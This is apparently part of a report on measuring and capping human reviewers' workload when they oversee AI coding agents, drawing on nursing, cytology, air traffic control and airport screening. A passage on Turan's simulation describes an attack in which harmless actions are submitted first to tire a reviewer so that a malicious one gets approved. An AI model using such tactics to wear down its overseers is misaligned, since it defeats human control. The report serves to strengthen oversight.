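This evidence makes it plausible that a code reviewer who has half as long to read a change will miss more. But an examiner or a radiologist on a fixed time allowance has to speed up, whereas a code reviewer can let the queue grow instead, as reviewers at the Jellyfish firms seem to have done. The patent and radiology findings apply to a software team only if overload shortens the time people spend on each change rather than just lengthening the wait, and whether it does is an open question.

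### A simulated reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents a widely applicable model of what overload could do to the oversight of AI agents. In the model, a coding agent's actions pass through an automatic guard, which gives each action a risk score. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the person, and Turan asks whether that always makes the system safer.

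In the simulation the reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions he or she has already seen:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays there.

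Turan ran this on 125 actions, such as deleting files or deploying code. Of these, 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
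| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So in the model, more human review can make a system less safe. An attacker can exploit this by submitting harmless actions before a malicious one. With C = 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval.

However, the decline in reliability is an assumption, and the main result follows from it almost directly. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula alone would put the share of them let through at about 52% when C = 25 and everything goes to the reviewer, not far from the 57% in the simulation. Nobody fitted the slope or the 20% floor to real reviewers, and Turan says a human study is still needed. The 125 actions were also deliberately chosen as hard cases, and one person labelled them. Three reviewers simulated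 by a language model agreed only moderately on which were risky.

The model also supports a capacity trigger less strongly than it first appears to. At C = 25, the best policy still sends 80 actions to a reviewer who starts to tire after 25, because the guard is so bad at judging hard cases by itself. The model also gives the reviewer no rest. If the agent paused after every 25 reviews and each break fully restored the reviewer, all 125 actions would get a reliable check in five batches, and no dangerous action would get through. Halting would then easily beat any choice of threshold, but the benefit depends on how well people recover during a break, which the simulation leaves out.

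### Too little work

Reviewers can also have too little to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rarely need to intervene in a system lose the ability to engage with it. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its failures. Their position paper gathers earlier findings and contains no new measurements of how attention varies with load.

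*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports figures for a related effect. Volunteers searching cluttered images for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A capacity trigger does not address this effect, because it reduces the number of changes a reviewer sees but not the share that are faulty. If AI-written code keeps improving, reviewers with a comfortable workload may still start to miss faults because they seldom find one.

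If reviewers pay poor attention on very quiet days as well as on very busy ones, a team that compares only those two extremes could see no difference and wrongly conclude that load doesn't matter. The team should look at ordinary days too.

### Testing the premise on a team's own records

A team can start with the records it already has. For each review, it needs the hours of work waiting for the reviewer when the review began, how long the change waited, the dwell time, and whether the reviewer wrote anything of substance. It should then compare each reviewer's own reviews at different loads, on changes of similar size and risk. If waits grow with load while dwell time and comments hold steady, review is getting slower but shows no sign yet of getting worse. The team should include changes that bypassed human review, since leaving them out would have hidden most of what happened at the company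 in He and colleagues' paper.

To link faults to reviewer overload, someone should trace each bug or outage to the change that introduced it and look up how busy the reviewer was on the day of the review. Every change needs the same follow-up period, say 90 days, or older changes will look worse just because they have had longer to fail.

Busy periods often coincide with deadlines, when authors write worse code, so extra faults after busy days may come from worse code rather than worse review. Staff absences help separate the two, because when a reviewer is on leave, the others have more to review but the incoming code is much the same. A team can get clearer evidence by capping reviewers' queues in randomly chosen weeks and leaving them uncapped in the rest.

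To estimate d, the team can give a random sample of changes to a second reviewer who has plenty of time and does not know the first verdict. If the original reviewers caught 12 faulty changes in the sample and the second reviewer finds 4 more, d is about 12 / 16, or 75%. The true figure will be somewhat lower, because the second reviewer also misses some faulty changes.

Small teams will struggle to get enough data. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in detection from 80% to 60%, a team needs roughly 80 faulty changes from busy periods and 80 from normal ones. If 5% of changes are faulty, that means about 1,600 changes from each period, which would take the four-reviewer team in the earlier example 40 busy working days and 40 normal ones. Seeded errors make the test much shorter, because the team knows where the faults are and can place as many as it needs.

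Before looking at the results, the team should decide how large a drop in detection would justify stopping work. If detection holds steady at every load the team has experienced, the problem is delay, and adding reviewers or reducing low-value changes would be a better remedy than a trigger. Detection could still drop under heavier loads, so the test is worth repeating whenever the agents speed up.

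## Working out how much review a team can do

To calculate utilisation, a team needs to know how much its members can check with proper care. Reid and colleagues proposed a maximum load for each reviewer but gave no figure. Hospitals, cancer-screening laboratories and air traffic control have had to set their own. None of their evidence comes from people who review the work of AI agents, though the laboratories' work is similar because a machine often examines the sample before a person does.

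### Patients per nurse

The simplest limit is a ratio. In January 2004 California began requiring its hospitals to have at least one nurse for every two patients in intensive care and one for every six on general medical and surgical wards. It tightened the second ratio to one for every five in 2005. Hospitals must add nurses when patients are sicker. Queensland followed in July 2016 with rules for certain wards in 27 public hospitals, where nurses may have an average of no more than four patients each by day and seven at night. Because the limit is an average, a nurse with a very sick patient can have fewer.

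The best-known evidence for ratios predates both rules. Aiken and colleagues (2002), in *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, combined a survey of 10,184 nurses with the records of 232,342 surgical patients at 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of a patient dying within 30 days of admission. An increase from four patients to eight therefore corresponds to 31% higher odds (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31). The estimated increase is the same for each added patient, so it does not identify a number of patients at which care breaks down. A legislature that sets the limit at five patients instead of six is therefore deciding how much risk reduction to pay for.

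Aiken and colleagues' *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010) used a 2006 survey of 22,336 nurses. On medical and surgical wards, nurses in California had about two fewer patients each than nurses in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The paper projected that matching California's ratios would have reduced surgical deaths by 13.9% in New Jersey and 10.6% in Pennsylvania.

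Both studies compare hospitals at one point in time. Well-staffed hospitals may also have better doctors or more money, and statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Cook and colleagues (2012) followed Californian hospitals from before the law to after it. They found that staffing improved where it had been below the new standard, but patient safety improved no more there than elsewhere.

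Queensland offers a better test, because McHugh and colleagues (2021) could compare the 27 hospitals with 28 others that the rules did not cover. Their study, *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation*, used the records of about 232,000 patients before the change and 257,000 after it. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7% in the others, though the rise could have been due to chance. Queensland did not choose the 27 hospitals at random, so something else that changed in them could explain part of the difference.

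Together, the studies make it likely that patients do better when each nurse has fewer of them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. A similar ratio would work badly for AI agents. The work each patient needs is fairly stable, but an upgrade can double an agent's output overnight, as in the earlier example, and a limit on the number of agents per reviewer would not account for the increase.

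### One hundred slides a day

A limit on items avoids that problem. Cytotechnologists screen cell samples under a microscope for signs of cancer, as in the Pap test for cervical cancer. Birdsong (2012) traces the US limit on their work to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* article about women harmed by missed abnormalities. Some of the laboratories responsible had screeners reading about 200 or more slides a day. Congress passed a law the next year, and since the 1990s federal rules have allowed each screener at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory that employs them.

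Birdsong says regulators had no robust data behind the figure of 100 but clearly needed a limit. In *Cytology Workload Issues*, a presentation for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, Gutierrez (2016) describes the figure as expert consensus. The rules treat it as a ceiling. A supervisor must set a lower limit for anyone whose performance calls for it and reassess each person every six months.

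A screener who reviews 100 slides in an eight-hour day has 4.8 minutes for each. The time per slide became harder to calculate when machines began to examine slides first. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, picks out 22 small areas of a slide, called fields of view, for the screener to check. The screener can report the slide as negative if all the fields look normal, but has to examine the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. A rival system, FocalPoint, followed in 2008 and shows ten fields. The original labels allowed 200 slides a day on ThinPrep and 170 on FocalPoint (Gagnon, 2012, *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload*).

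Laboratories counted machine-read slides in different ways, so in 2010 the FDA issued *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*. A slide on which the screener checks only the fields of view counts as half a slide. A full examination counts as one, and a slide that needs both counts as one and a half. The daily total still must not exceed 100. If f is the share of machine-read slides that go on to a full examination, each slide counts on average as 0.5 × (1 − f) + 1.5 × f, or 0.5 + f. A screener who fully examines a fifth of the slides may therefore read about 142 a day, and one who fully examines none may read 200.

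Critics objected that nobody had shown a person could work at that pace. Writing for a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening*, pointed out that the highest average in the ThinPrep approval trial, 230 slides a day, came from someone who had screened for 4.2 hours a day. That person actually read about 120 slides a day, and the trial scaled the result up to eight hours without allowing for fatigue. Elsheikh also timed slide handling and computer use, which take 91 of the 144 seconds a screener has for each slide at 200 slides a day. That leaves 53 seconds to view 22 fields.

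### Accuracy below the cap

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested what happens when the same screeners work faster. Three people worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks they aimed for about 15% more. Colleagues rescreened every slide. Elsheikh also reports a similar study on FocalPoint, again with three screeners.

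Both studies counted every slide as one, so their "100 slides" is not the same as 100 slides under the legal count. The table converts their figures using the FDA's weights, on the assumption that every full examination followed a check of the fields of view.

| System and pace | Slides a day | Share fully examined | Slides a day by the FDA's count | Minutes a slide | Slides called abnormal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
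| ThinPrep, usual | 87.8 | 25.2% | 66 | 5.0 | 10.4% |
| ThinPrep, fastest | 118.5 | 20.1% | 83 | 3.7 | 8.3% |
| FocalPoint, usual | 76.7 | 38% | 67 | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| FocalPoint, fastest | 114.1 | 19% | 79 | 3.7 | 10.5% |

Detection appears to have dropped while the screeners were still well under the legal limit. The estimated share of abnormal slides they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, although the difference could be due to chance. In later interviews, the three screeners said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. (The individual results in the ThinPrep study add up to 8.6% rather than 8.3% at the fastest pace, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

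The ThinPrep screeners also spent less time at the microscope in the fast phase, 6.7 hours a day instead of 7.3, because they ran out of slides. So a longer day cannot explain their extra misses. Less time on each slide is a more likely cause.

In 2011 the task force recommended that laboratories keep their average below 70 slides a day by the FDA's count, with at most seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift. But the two experiments that informed the limits covered only six people over a few weeks, and Elsheikh, who chaired the task force, had helped run both.

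Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), the instructions for a newer product that shows screeners a gallery of cells chosen by AI, again counts each AI-assisted review as half a slide. In the company's study of 12 screeners, median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds, and the faster screeners detected abnormalities about as well as the slower ones. This result is compatible with the earlier findings, despite seeming to point the other way, because the study compared people who each worked at their own pace. A naturally quick screener can be excellent and still get worse when pushed to go faster.

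Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, followed a Texas laboratory that adopted the Genius system. Cases per screener rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, and the laboratory reported slightly more abnormal results. The researchers, one of whom works for Hologic, did not check the results against biopsies, so some of the additional findings may have been false alarms. The study also provides little evidence about the legal limit, because even the busiest of the screeners who worked only with the AI averaged 122.5 cases a day, which counts as about 61 slides if none also needed a full examination.

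Regulators still disagree about the limit. New York has had a limit of 80 Pap slides a day, stricter than the federal one, although a laboratory director could approve up to 96 for an accurate and experienced screener. Revisions proposed in August 2026 in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* appear to raise the limit to 100 and remove individual approvals. They would also require at least eight hours spent examining slides for the full 100, whereas the existing standard refers to an eight-hour workday.

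Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with personal ones. The software would track how long each screener took over the previous two to four weeks and adjust that person's count to match. This would suit people who are naturally quick, but it would also give a higher allowance to anyone who started skimming. Gutierrez suggested confining the weights to a range taken from a timing study of 102 screeners, which would limit how far skimming could raise an allowance. A software team that sets capacity from its own review logs has the same problem, and usually has no such study from which to set a range.

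### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

Air traffic control bases its limit on how long tasks take. Controllers divide the sky into blocks called sectors, each handled by one person or a small team. The Monitor Alert Parameter is the number of aircraft in a sector at which a computer warns managers that traffic may soon be too heavy. Managers can then accept the load for a while, assign another controller, split the sector or reroute flights.

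*Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*, by Hanson, Gulding and Afshar, describes the older method of setting this number. The FAA assumed that each aircraft needed 36 seconds, or 0.6 minutes, of a controller's time. If aircraft take nine minutes on average to cross a sector, the limit is 9 / 0.6 = 15 aircraft. This is Little's law again, with the controller's maximum handling rate in place of the arrival rate. The FAA capped the result at 18 and let local managers move it up or down by three, or further with extra approval.

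The 36 seconds seem to include a safety margin. In *Applications of a Macroscopic Model for En Route Sector Capacity*, Welch, Andrews and colleagues treat a controller team as full when it is busy 80% of the time. On that basis, the FAA's limits imply about 28 seconds of work per aircraft.

Those 28 seconds cover the work of accepting an aircraft from one neighbouring sector and passing it to another, which grows in proportion to traffic. Controllers also have to keep aircraft apart. Doubling the number of aircraft in the same airspace roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could come too close, and in a small sector they have less room to avoid one another. Welch and colleagues add this work to the calculation. With the constants they estimated for the northeastern United States, the share of time a team is busy comes to

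G = 0.1 + 28N/T + 7.9N²/Q,

where N is the number of aircraft, T is the crossing time in seconds and Q is the sector's volume in cubic nautical miles. The 0.1 is background work that does not depend on traffic. Setting G to 0.8 gives the sector's capacity. For a nine-minute crossing, that is 11 aircraft in a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles but only 6 in one of 1,000. The old formula allowed 15 in both.

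Welch and colleagues warned that the formula could permit dangerously dense traffic in small sectors, while the ceiling of 18 was too low for many large ones. Their own model also has a weakness, because they estimated its task times from the busiest traffic that controllers had handled, when the controllers may not have been working carefully. When they compared both methods with peak traffic in 25 New York sectors, the model fitted better in small sectors but no better overall.

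Local managers had already corrected some of the formula's errors. In one Miami sector that Hanson and colleagues examined, the formula gave a limit of 18, but the managers had set it at 10. A few very slow crossings had raised the average to 15.5 minutes, although half the flights crossed in 10.4 minutes or less. In another sector, where traffic was unusually uniform, the formula gave about 11 and the managers had chosen 15. Hanson and colleagues advised the FAA to weigh the cost of a new method before paying for one, since the managers' experience seemed to be compensating for the formula's flaws.

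The agency replaced the formula anyway. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) announced a model based on workload, developed with the research organisation MITRE. It explained that crossing time did not reflect the complexity of a sector's traffic or changes in its workload over the years, and that the old method did not cover sectors that controllers often combine. The National Academies' *Study Charge and Background* describes a model that MITRE was already developing in the early 2000s. That model simulates a sector's traffic and adds up the time for the tasks each event creates, such as the checks a controller makes when an aircraft changes altitude. Managers can still adjust the limits. The FAA's current rule, *Monitor Alert Parameter*, gives storms and equipment failures as reasons to do so.

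Code review has some of the same quadratic growth. If a reviewer has to check each open change for conflicts with the others, 20 open changes form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. Each change may therefore take longer to review as the backlog grows.

### Capacity for a team of six

Suppose six reviewers check the work of coding agents. Each has five hours a day for review, and a careful review takes 12 minutes on average. The team therefore has 30 hours a day, enough to check at most 150 items. It plans for 120, or 80% of the maximum, to leave room for busy days and for items that take longer than expected. The 80% matches the ceiling Welch and colleagues used for controllers, but nobody has shown that it is right for code reviewers.

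Five hours of review in a full working day is close to what screeners manage. Elsheikh cites a survey of 312 screeners in which actual screening took five to six hours a day, and says that most screeners become less accurate after four hours. Developers also have their own code to write, which leaves less time for review.

The 12 minutes is an average over items that take very different amounts of time. Suppose 70% of changes are routine and take 6 minutes each, while 30% are hard and take 26. If the agents move on to more difficult work and half the changes are hard, the average rises to 16 minutes. The same 120 items then need 32 hours of review, two more than the team has. A trigger based on the number of items would not detect this overload, because the count is still 120.

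Absences reduce the hours available for review. With one reviewer away, the team has 25 hours and should plan for 100 items. With two away, it should plan for 80. If each reviewer is away one working day in ten, the long-run average is 27 hours, or 108 items, but each day's plan should be based on the number of reviewers present that day.

Reviewers also differ in what they can review. The National Academies note that air traffic controllers may direct traffic only in the areas they are certified for. If only two of the six reviewers understand the payment system, the team has ten hours a day to review payment changes, even if the other four are free.

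AI pre-screening can raise or lower the number of items a team can review, depending on which work it leaves to people. The table shows the alternatives.

| Situation | Review hours | Minutes an item | Maximum items a day | Planned at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual mix | 30 | 12 | 150 | 120 |
| One reviewer away | 25 | 12 | 125 | 100 |
| Half the items hard | 30 | 16 | 112 | 90 |
| AI approves all routine items, people review the rest | 30 | 26 | 69 | 55 |
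| AI shortens every review, but a fifth of items also get a full one | 30 | 8.4 | 214 | 171 |

In the fourth row, the AI removes 70% of the items but only 35% of the work, because it takes the easy ones. Of the usual 120 changes, 36 reach a person, and reviewing them takes 15.6 hours instead of 24. The team could plan for about 185 changes a day from the agents. If a manager saw the reviewers' queues shrink by 70% and let the agents submit 400 changes a day, the reviewers would get 120 hard changes, which need 52 hours.

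In cervical screening, sorting can greatly change the mix of slides that people review. In *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists via excluding cytology-negative slides*, an AI system marked nearly 70% of slides as negative, and cytologists agreed on 98.27% of those. In the researchers' earlier screening projects, nearly 80% of slides were negative. At those rates, excluding the slides the AI marks as negative would raise the abnormal share of a screener's slides from about a fifth to more than three-fifths. The AI would also mark as negative about 12 abnormal slides in every 1,000 it examined, though none of those in the study were high-grade. If a team checks a sample of what the AI approves, as laboratories do when they rescreen a share of negative slides, that time comes out of the same 30 hours.

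The last row uses the FDA's weights. A review guided by the AI takes 6 minutes, and an item that also needs a full review takes 18. The average is 12 × (0.5 + f) minutes, so the AI saves time only while f, the share of items that need both, is below half. But if tired reviewers stop ordering full reviews, f falls and the team's calculated capacity rises. In the ThinPrep study, f fell from 25.2% to 20.1% as the screeners hurried, which would raise capacity by 7% in this example. To guard against this, the task force said screeners should fully examine at least 15% of slides, or twice the share they find abnormal if that is higher.

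The same caution applies to the 12 minutes. If the team took its figure from logs of a hurried month when reviews averaged 8 minutes, it would calculate a maximum of 225 items a day and conclude it had plenty of spare capacity. It should instead time unhurried reviews of each type of change, and use second reviewers or seeded errors to check that reviewers working at that pace catch an acceptable share of faults.

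The team can then state its capacity as 30 hours of careful review a day, and count each arriving change as 6 minutes, or 26 if it is hard. On the day when half of the 120 changes are hard, utilisation is 32 / 30, or about 1.07, so the team can see the overload before anyone has to hurry. The team will need to time its reviews again after every major upgrade to the agents, which may come more often than the laboratories' six-monthly reassessments.

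## Choosing the signals that show overload

Once a team has stated its capacity in hours, it needs signals that show when the work exceeds that capacity. Reid and colleagues suggest tracking six: the age of the approval queue, approvals per hour, dwell time, the escalation rate, the override rate and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. They do not rank the six or explain how each can mislead. The table covers all six and adds backlog, utilisation, the number of reviewers on duty and the workload that reviewers report.

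| Signal | What it measures | How quickly it moves | Cost to collect | What makes it mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backlog in items | Changes waiting | Minutes | Almost none | A hard change counts the same as an easy one |
| Backlog in hours | Review time the waiting changes need | Minutes | Low, once the team has timed each type of change | Hurried reviews empty the queue |
| Backlog age | How long waiting changes have been in the queue | Hours to days | Almost none | One forgotten change can look like overload |
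| Utilisation | Incoming work divided by careful review capacity | A day | Low | It falls if the team recalculates capacity from hurried reviews |
| Reviewers on duty | Capacity lost to absence | At once | Almost none | It ignores the load on those present, as the FAA's staffing triggers did |
| Approvals per hour | Speed of decisions | An hour | Almost none | It rises when work gets easier and also when scrutiny falls |
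| Dwell time | Time spent on a change before deciding | Hours | Low | A change left open over lunch looks like a careful review |
| Override rate | Share of the agents' work that reviewers reject or alter | Days to weeks | Low | Better agents lower it too |
| Escalation rate | Share of the agents' actions sent to a person | At once | Low | It depends on the settings of the automatic guard |
| Reported workload | How demanding reviewers find the work | Days | A minute or two per answer | People can feel confident while missing faults |
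| Seeded-error detection | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch | Days in a large team, weeks in a small one | High | Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones |

Most of these readings can come from one log. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, advises organisations to record every oversight decision with the reviewer's identity, the reasons and a timestamp. For waits and dwell times, the log must also record when each change arrived and when the reviewer opened it.

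### Why backlog alone fails

The team of six in the earlier example has 30 hours of review time a day, enough for 150 changes at a careful 12 minutes each. Suppose the agents start submitting 180 changes a day. The backlog grows by 30 a day and reaches 150 after five working days. The reviewers then cut each review to 8 minutes, which raises their apparent capacity to 225 changes a day. They clear the backlog in less than four days and it stays empty, so a trigger set at 200 waiting changes never fires.

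| Reading, with 180 changes arriving a day | 12-minute reviews | 8-minute reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backlog | Grows by 30 a day | Shrinks by 45 a day, then stays at zero |
| Changes finished per hour of review | 5 | 7.5 |
| Utilisation, using the times in the log | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Utilisation, using a fixed 12 minutes | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Faulty changes approved a day | 1.5 | 3.6 |

The last row is based on the assumptions that 5% of changes are faulty and that reviewers catch 80% of faults normally but 60% when they hurry. Nobody has measured how many more faults code reviewers miss when they spend a third less time, so the size of the rise is only an illustration.

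Utilisation calculated from the log drops to 0.8, the level the team planned for. If the team keeps the 12 minutes fixed, utilisation stays at 1.2 however fast people work. The 30 hours available are then 83% of the 36 hours needed. Naito calls this percentage the coverage ratio.

Fixed review times would catch the overload in this example, but they cannot show whether 12 minutes is still the right figure. If better tools let reviewers do the same job in 8 minutes, the trigger would halt the agents unnecessarily. Reviewers might also start skimming while utilisation is still acceptable, because they face a deadline or have come to trust the agents. The team therefore needs at least one signal of workload and another of review quality. A faster pace is probably fine if the backlog is empty and reviewers still catch the usual share of seeded errors, but not if they catch fewer.

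### Time in the queue

The number of waiting changes is also a poor guide to how long they will wait. Suppose 60 routine changes are waiting for four reviewers, and 30 hard changes to the payment system are waiting for the two reviewers who understand it. The routine changes need 6 hours of review, and their reviewers together have 20 hours a day, so the last change will wait 0.3 days. The payment changes need 13 hours, and their reviewers together have 10 hours a day, so the last change will wait 1.3 days, more than four times as long, even though that queue is half the length.

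Computer networks have the same problem. A router queues data packets in a buffer when they arrive faster than the outgoing line can carry them. *Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm, CoDel, that detects when such a queue has become harmful. The paper distinguishes a "good" queue, which absorbs a burst and soon drains, from a "bad" queue, which persists and only adds delay.

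CoDel times how long each packet spends in the buffer and tracks the shortest time over a recent interval, normally 100 milliseconds. If that shortest time exceeds a target, typically about 5 milliseconds, the queue has persisted throughout the interval, and the router starts dropping packets to make the senders slow down. If even one packet went straight through, the queue is not persistent and the router doesn't drop packets.

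The shortest wait can distinguish a leftover backlog from a daily burst of submissions when averages can't. For example, the review team could finish its planned 120 changes a day in either of two situations. In one, the agents submit all 120 first thing in the morning and the reviewers finish them by evening. In the other, the changes arrive evenly through the day, but 60 are left over from an earlier surge. In both, an average of 60 changes are waiting and the average wait is half a working day. But in the first situation the changes reviewed earliest hardly wait at all, while in the second every change waits half a day.

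The second team, however, is keeping up. Its backlog will disappear once it has cleared 60 old changes, which takes 12 hours. Nichols and colleagues make a similar point about networks, where the length of a queue is not enough to tell how fast the senders are sending. A team should read delay together with utilisation to see whether it has an old surge to clear or more work than it can do.

CoDel needs some changes before it suits human reviewers. Reviewers often choose what to read next, and if they take an urgent change immediately, the shortest wait drops to zero while other work sits untouched. It helps to measure each type of change separately and to record the age of the oldest change still waiting. That age keeps rising even on a day when nobody reviews anything. CoDel updates its reading only when a packet leaves the buffer, so it would have no new wait to record that day.

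Waiting times also lag behind the backlog. If the agents submit 300 changes overnight, the first ones reviewed in the morning will have waited only a few hours, although the last will wait two more working days. The backlog in hours shows the coming delay immediately. Ignoring a burst is sensible where nothing takes effect without approval, but riskier where the agents' actions go ahead unless somebody objects.

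### Approvals, overrides and dwell time

Several signals can move differently in the same group of reviewers. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 reviewers of AI-written pull requests in open-source projects over seven months and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' work.

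Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the longer times and the rise in approvals is that reviewers grew used to approving while their workload increased, so changes waited longer and got less attention. Seen alone, the longer times could suggest more careful reviewing, and the approvals could suggest better code. The fall in comments is partly the same finding as the rise in approvals, because an approval naturally contains fewer comments than an objection. The study also had no direct measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during 2025 that may have improved their code.

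Approvals rose more with the number of AI-written changes a person had already reviewed than with the date. This suggests that override rates can gradually fall as reviewers get used to an agent, whether or not they are busy. A falling override rate is therefore weak evidence of overload, though it is a reason to test whether reviewers still catch errors.

The 13.5 hours includes the wait for a reviewer, so it is not dwell time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approvals hold steady, or that don't rise as the agents' work becomes more complex. They would also track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher.

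Dwell time is most useful when measured separately for each type of change. In the earlier example, routine changes take 6 minutes and hard ones 26, for an average of 12. If reviewers approve the routine changes after only a minute each but still read the hard ones properly, the average falls to 8.5 minutes. If they halve their time on the hard changes instead, it falls to 8.1. The averages are nearly the same, but halving the time on hard changes is probably much riskier.

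Override rates also depend on who is on duty. Of Turan's three simulated reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 test actions safe and the cautious one called 45 safe. If real reviewers differ even half as much, a new shift could change the override rate more than overload does.

The escalation rate measures how much work is being sent to reviewers, so it can rise before the queue does. It depends heavily on how the organisation has set the automatic guard. One setting of Turan's guard sent 26% of routine actions to a person, and a stricter one sent 88%. Changing the agent can have a similar effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A team that switched from the second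 system to the first would have a third more work to review, which it could hardly have predicted from the accuracy scores.

### Asking the reviewers

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which was developed for pilots and published in 1988. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The short version averages the six ratings. In the full version, people also choose which scale in each pair of scales contributed more to their workload, and the scales chosen most often get more weight.

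In a comparison with only 17 participants, *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025) found a median completion time of 81 seconds for the short version and 156 for the full one. If six reviewers each completed the short version once a day, it would take about eight minutes in total, but asking after every 12-minute review would add 11% to review time. The team also has to stick to one version because the weights change the score. People who completed the full version averaged 65 with the weights and 52 without them.

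NASA-TLX scores are hard to interpret. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) found 'severe drawbacks' in the questionnaire and little evidence from their experiment that it responds to differences that matter to designers of computer systems. Equal steps on the scale do not represent equal increases in workload, so a rise from 40 to 50 may mean something different from a rise from 70 to 80. People may also rate a task as harder because they think they did badly at it.

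People under pressure often keep their performance steady by trying harder, at least for a while. Babaei and colleagues point out that the questionnaire's overall score does not capture this well, but a team that looks at the effort and time-pressure ratings separately might see the strain before detection falls.

A low workload rating does not show that reviewers are catching errors, because they cannot report faults they did not notice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the fault. A high rating is still a good reason to ask reviewers what has changed.

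### Seeded errors

Many airports test their baggage screeners with threat image projection. The X-ray system occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could compare the two tests. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at spotting planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. Screeners found 79% of the real items,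 a lower rate than for the planted ones. Seeded errors can therefore show whether detection is rising or falling, but they probably overstate the detection rate.

Planted images can also show how workload affects detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted items after ten minutes. Their detection rate dropped by 2% at first, then fell faster as the shift went on.

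The main difficulty for a small team is getting enough seeds. If reviewers catch a share d of n seeded errors, an approximate 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n).

Suppose they catch 40 out of 50. Then d is 0.80 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20/50), or about 0.11, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With 100 seeds the margin narrows to 8 percentage points, and with about 250 it is 5. (The formula works poorly with very few seeds or when reviewers catch nearly all of them.)

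If the team of six adds four seeded changes to its usual 120 a day, it will reach 50 seeds in two and a half weeks and 250 in about three months. Reviewing the four takes 48 minutes a day, or 2.7% of the team's 30 hours. Preparing them may well take longer. If each convincing fault takes half an hour to write, the four will take two hours a day.

A team that suspects overload could plant ten seeds in one day, which would take two hours to review. If detection were still 80%, reviewers would catch five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a score that low would be good evidence that detection had fallen. But if detection had dropped to 60%, they would still catch six or more nearly two-thirds of the time. A good score on ten seeds is therefore little reassurance, and the test adds work on a day when reviewers may already have too much.

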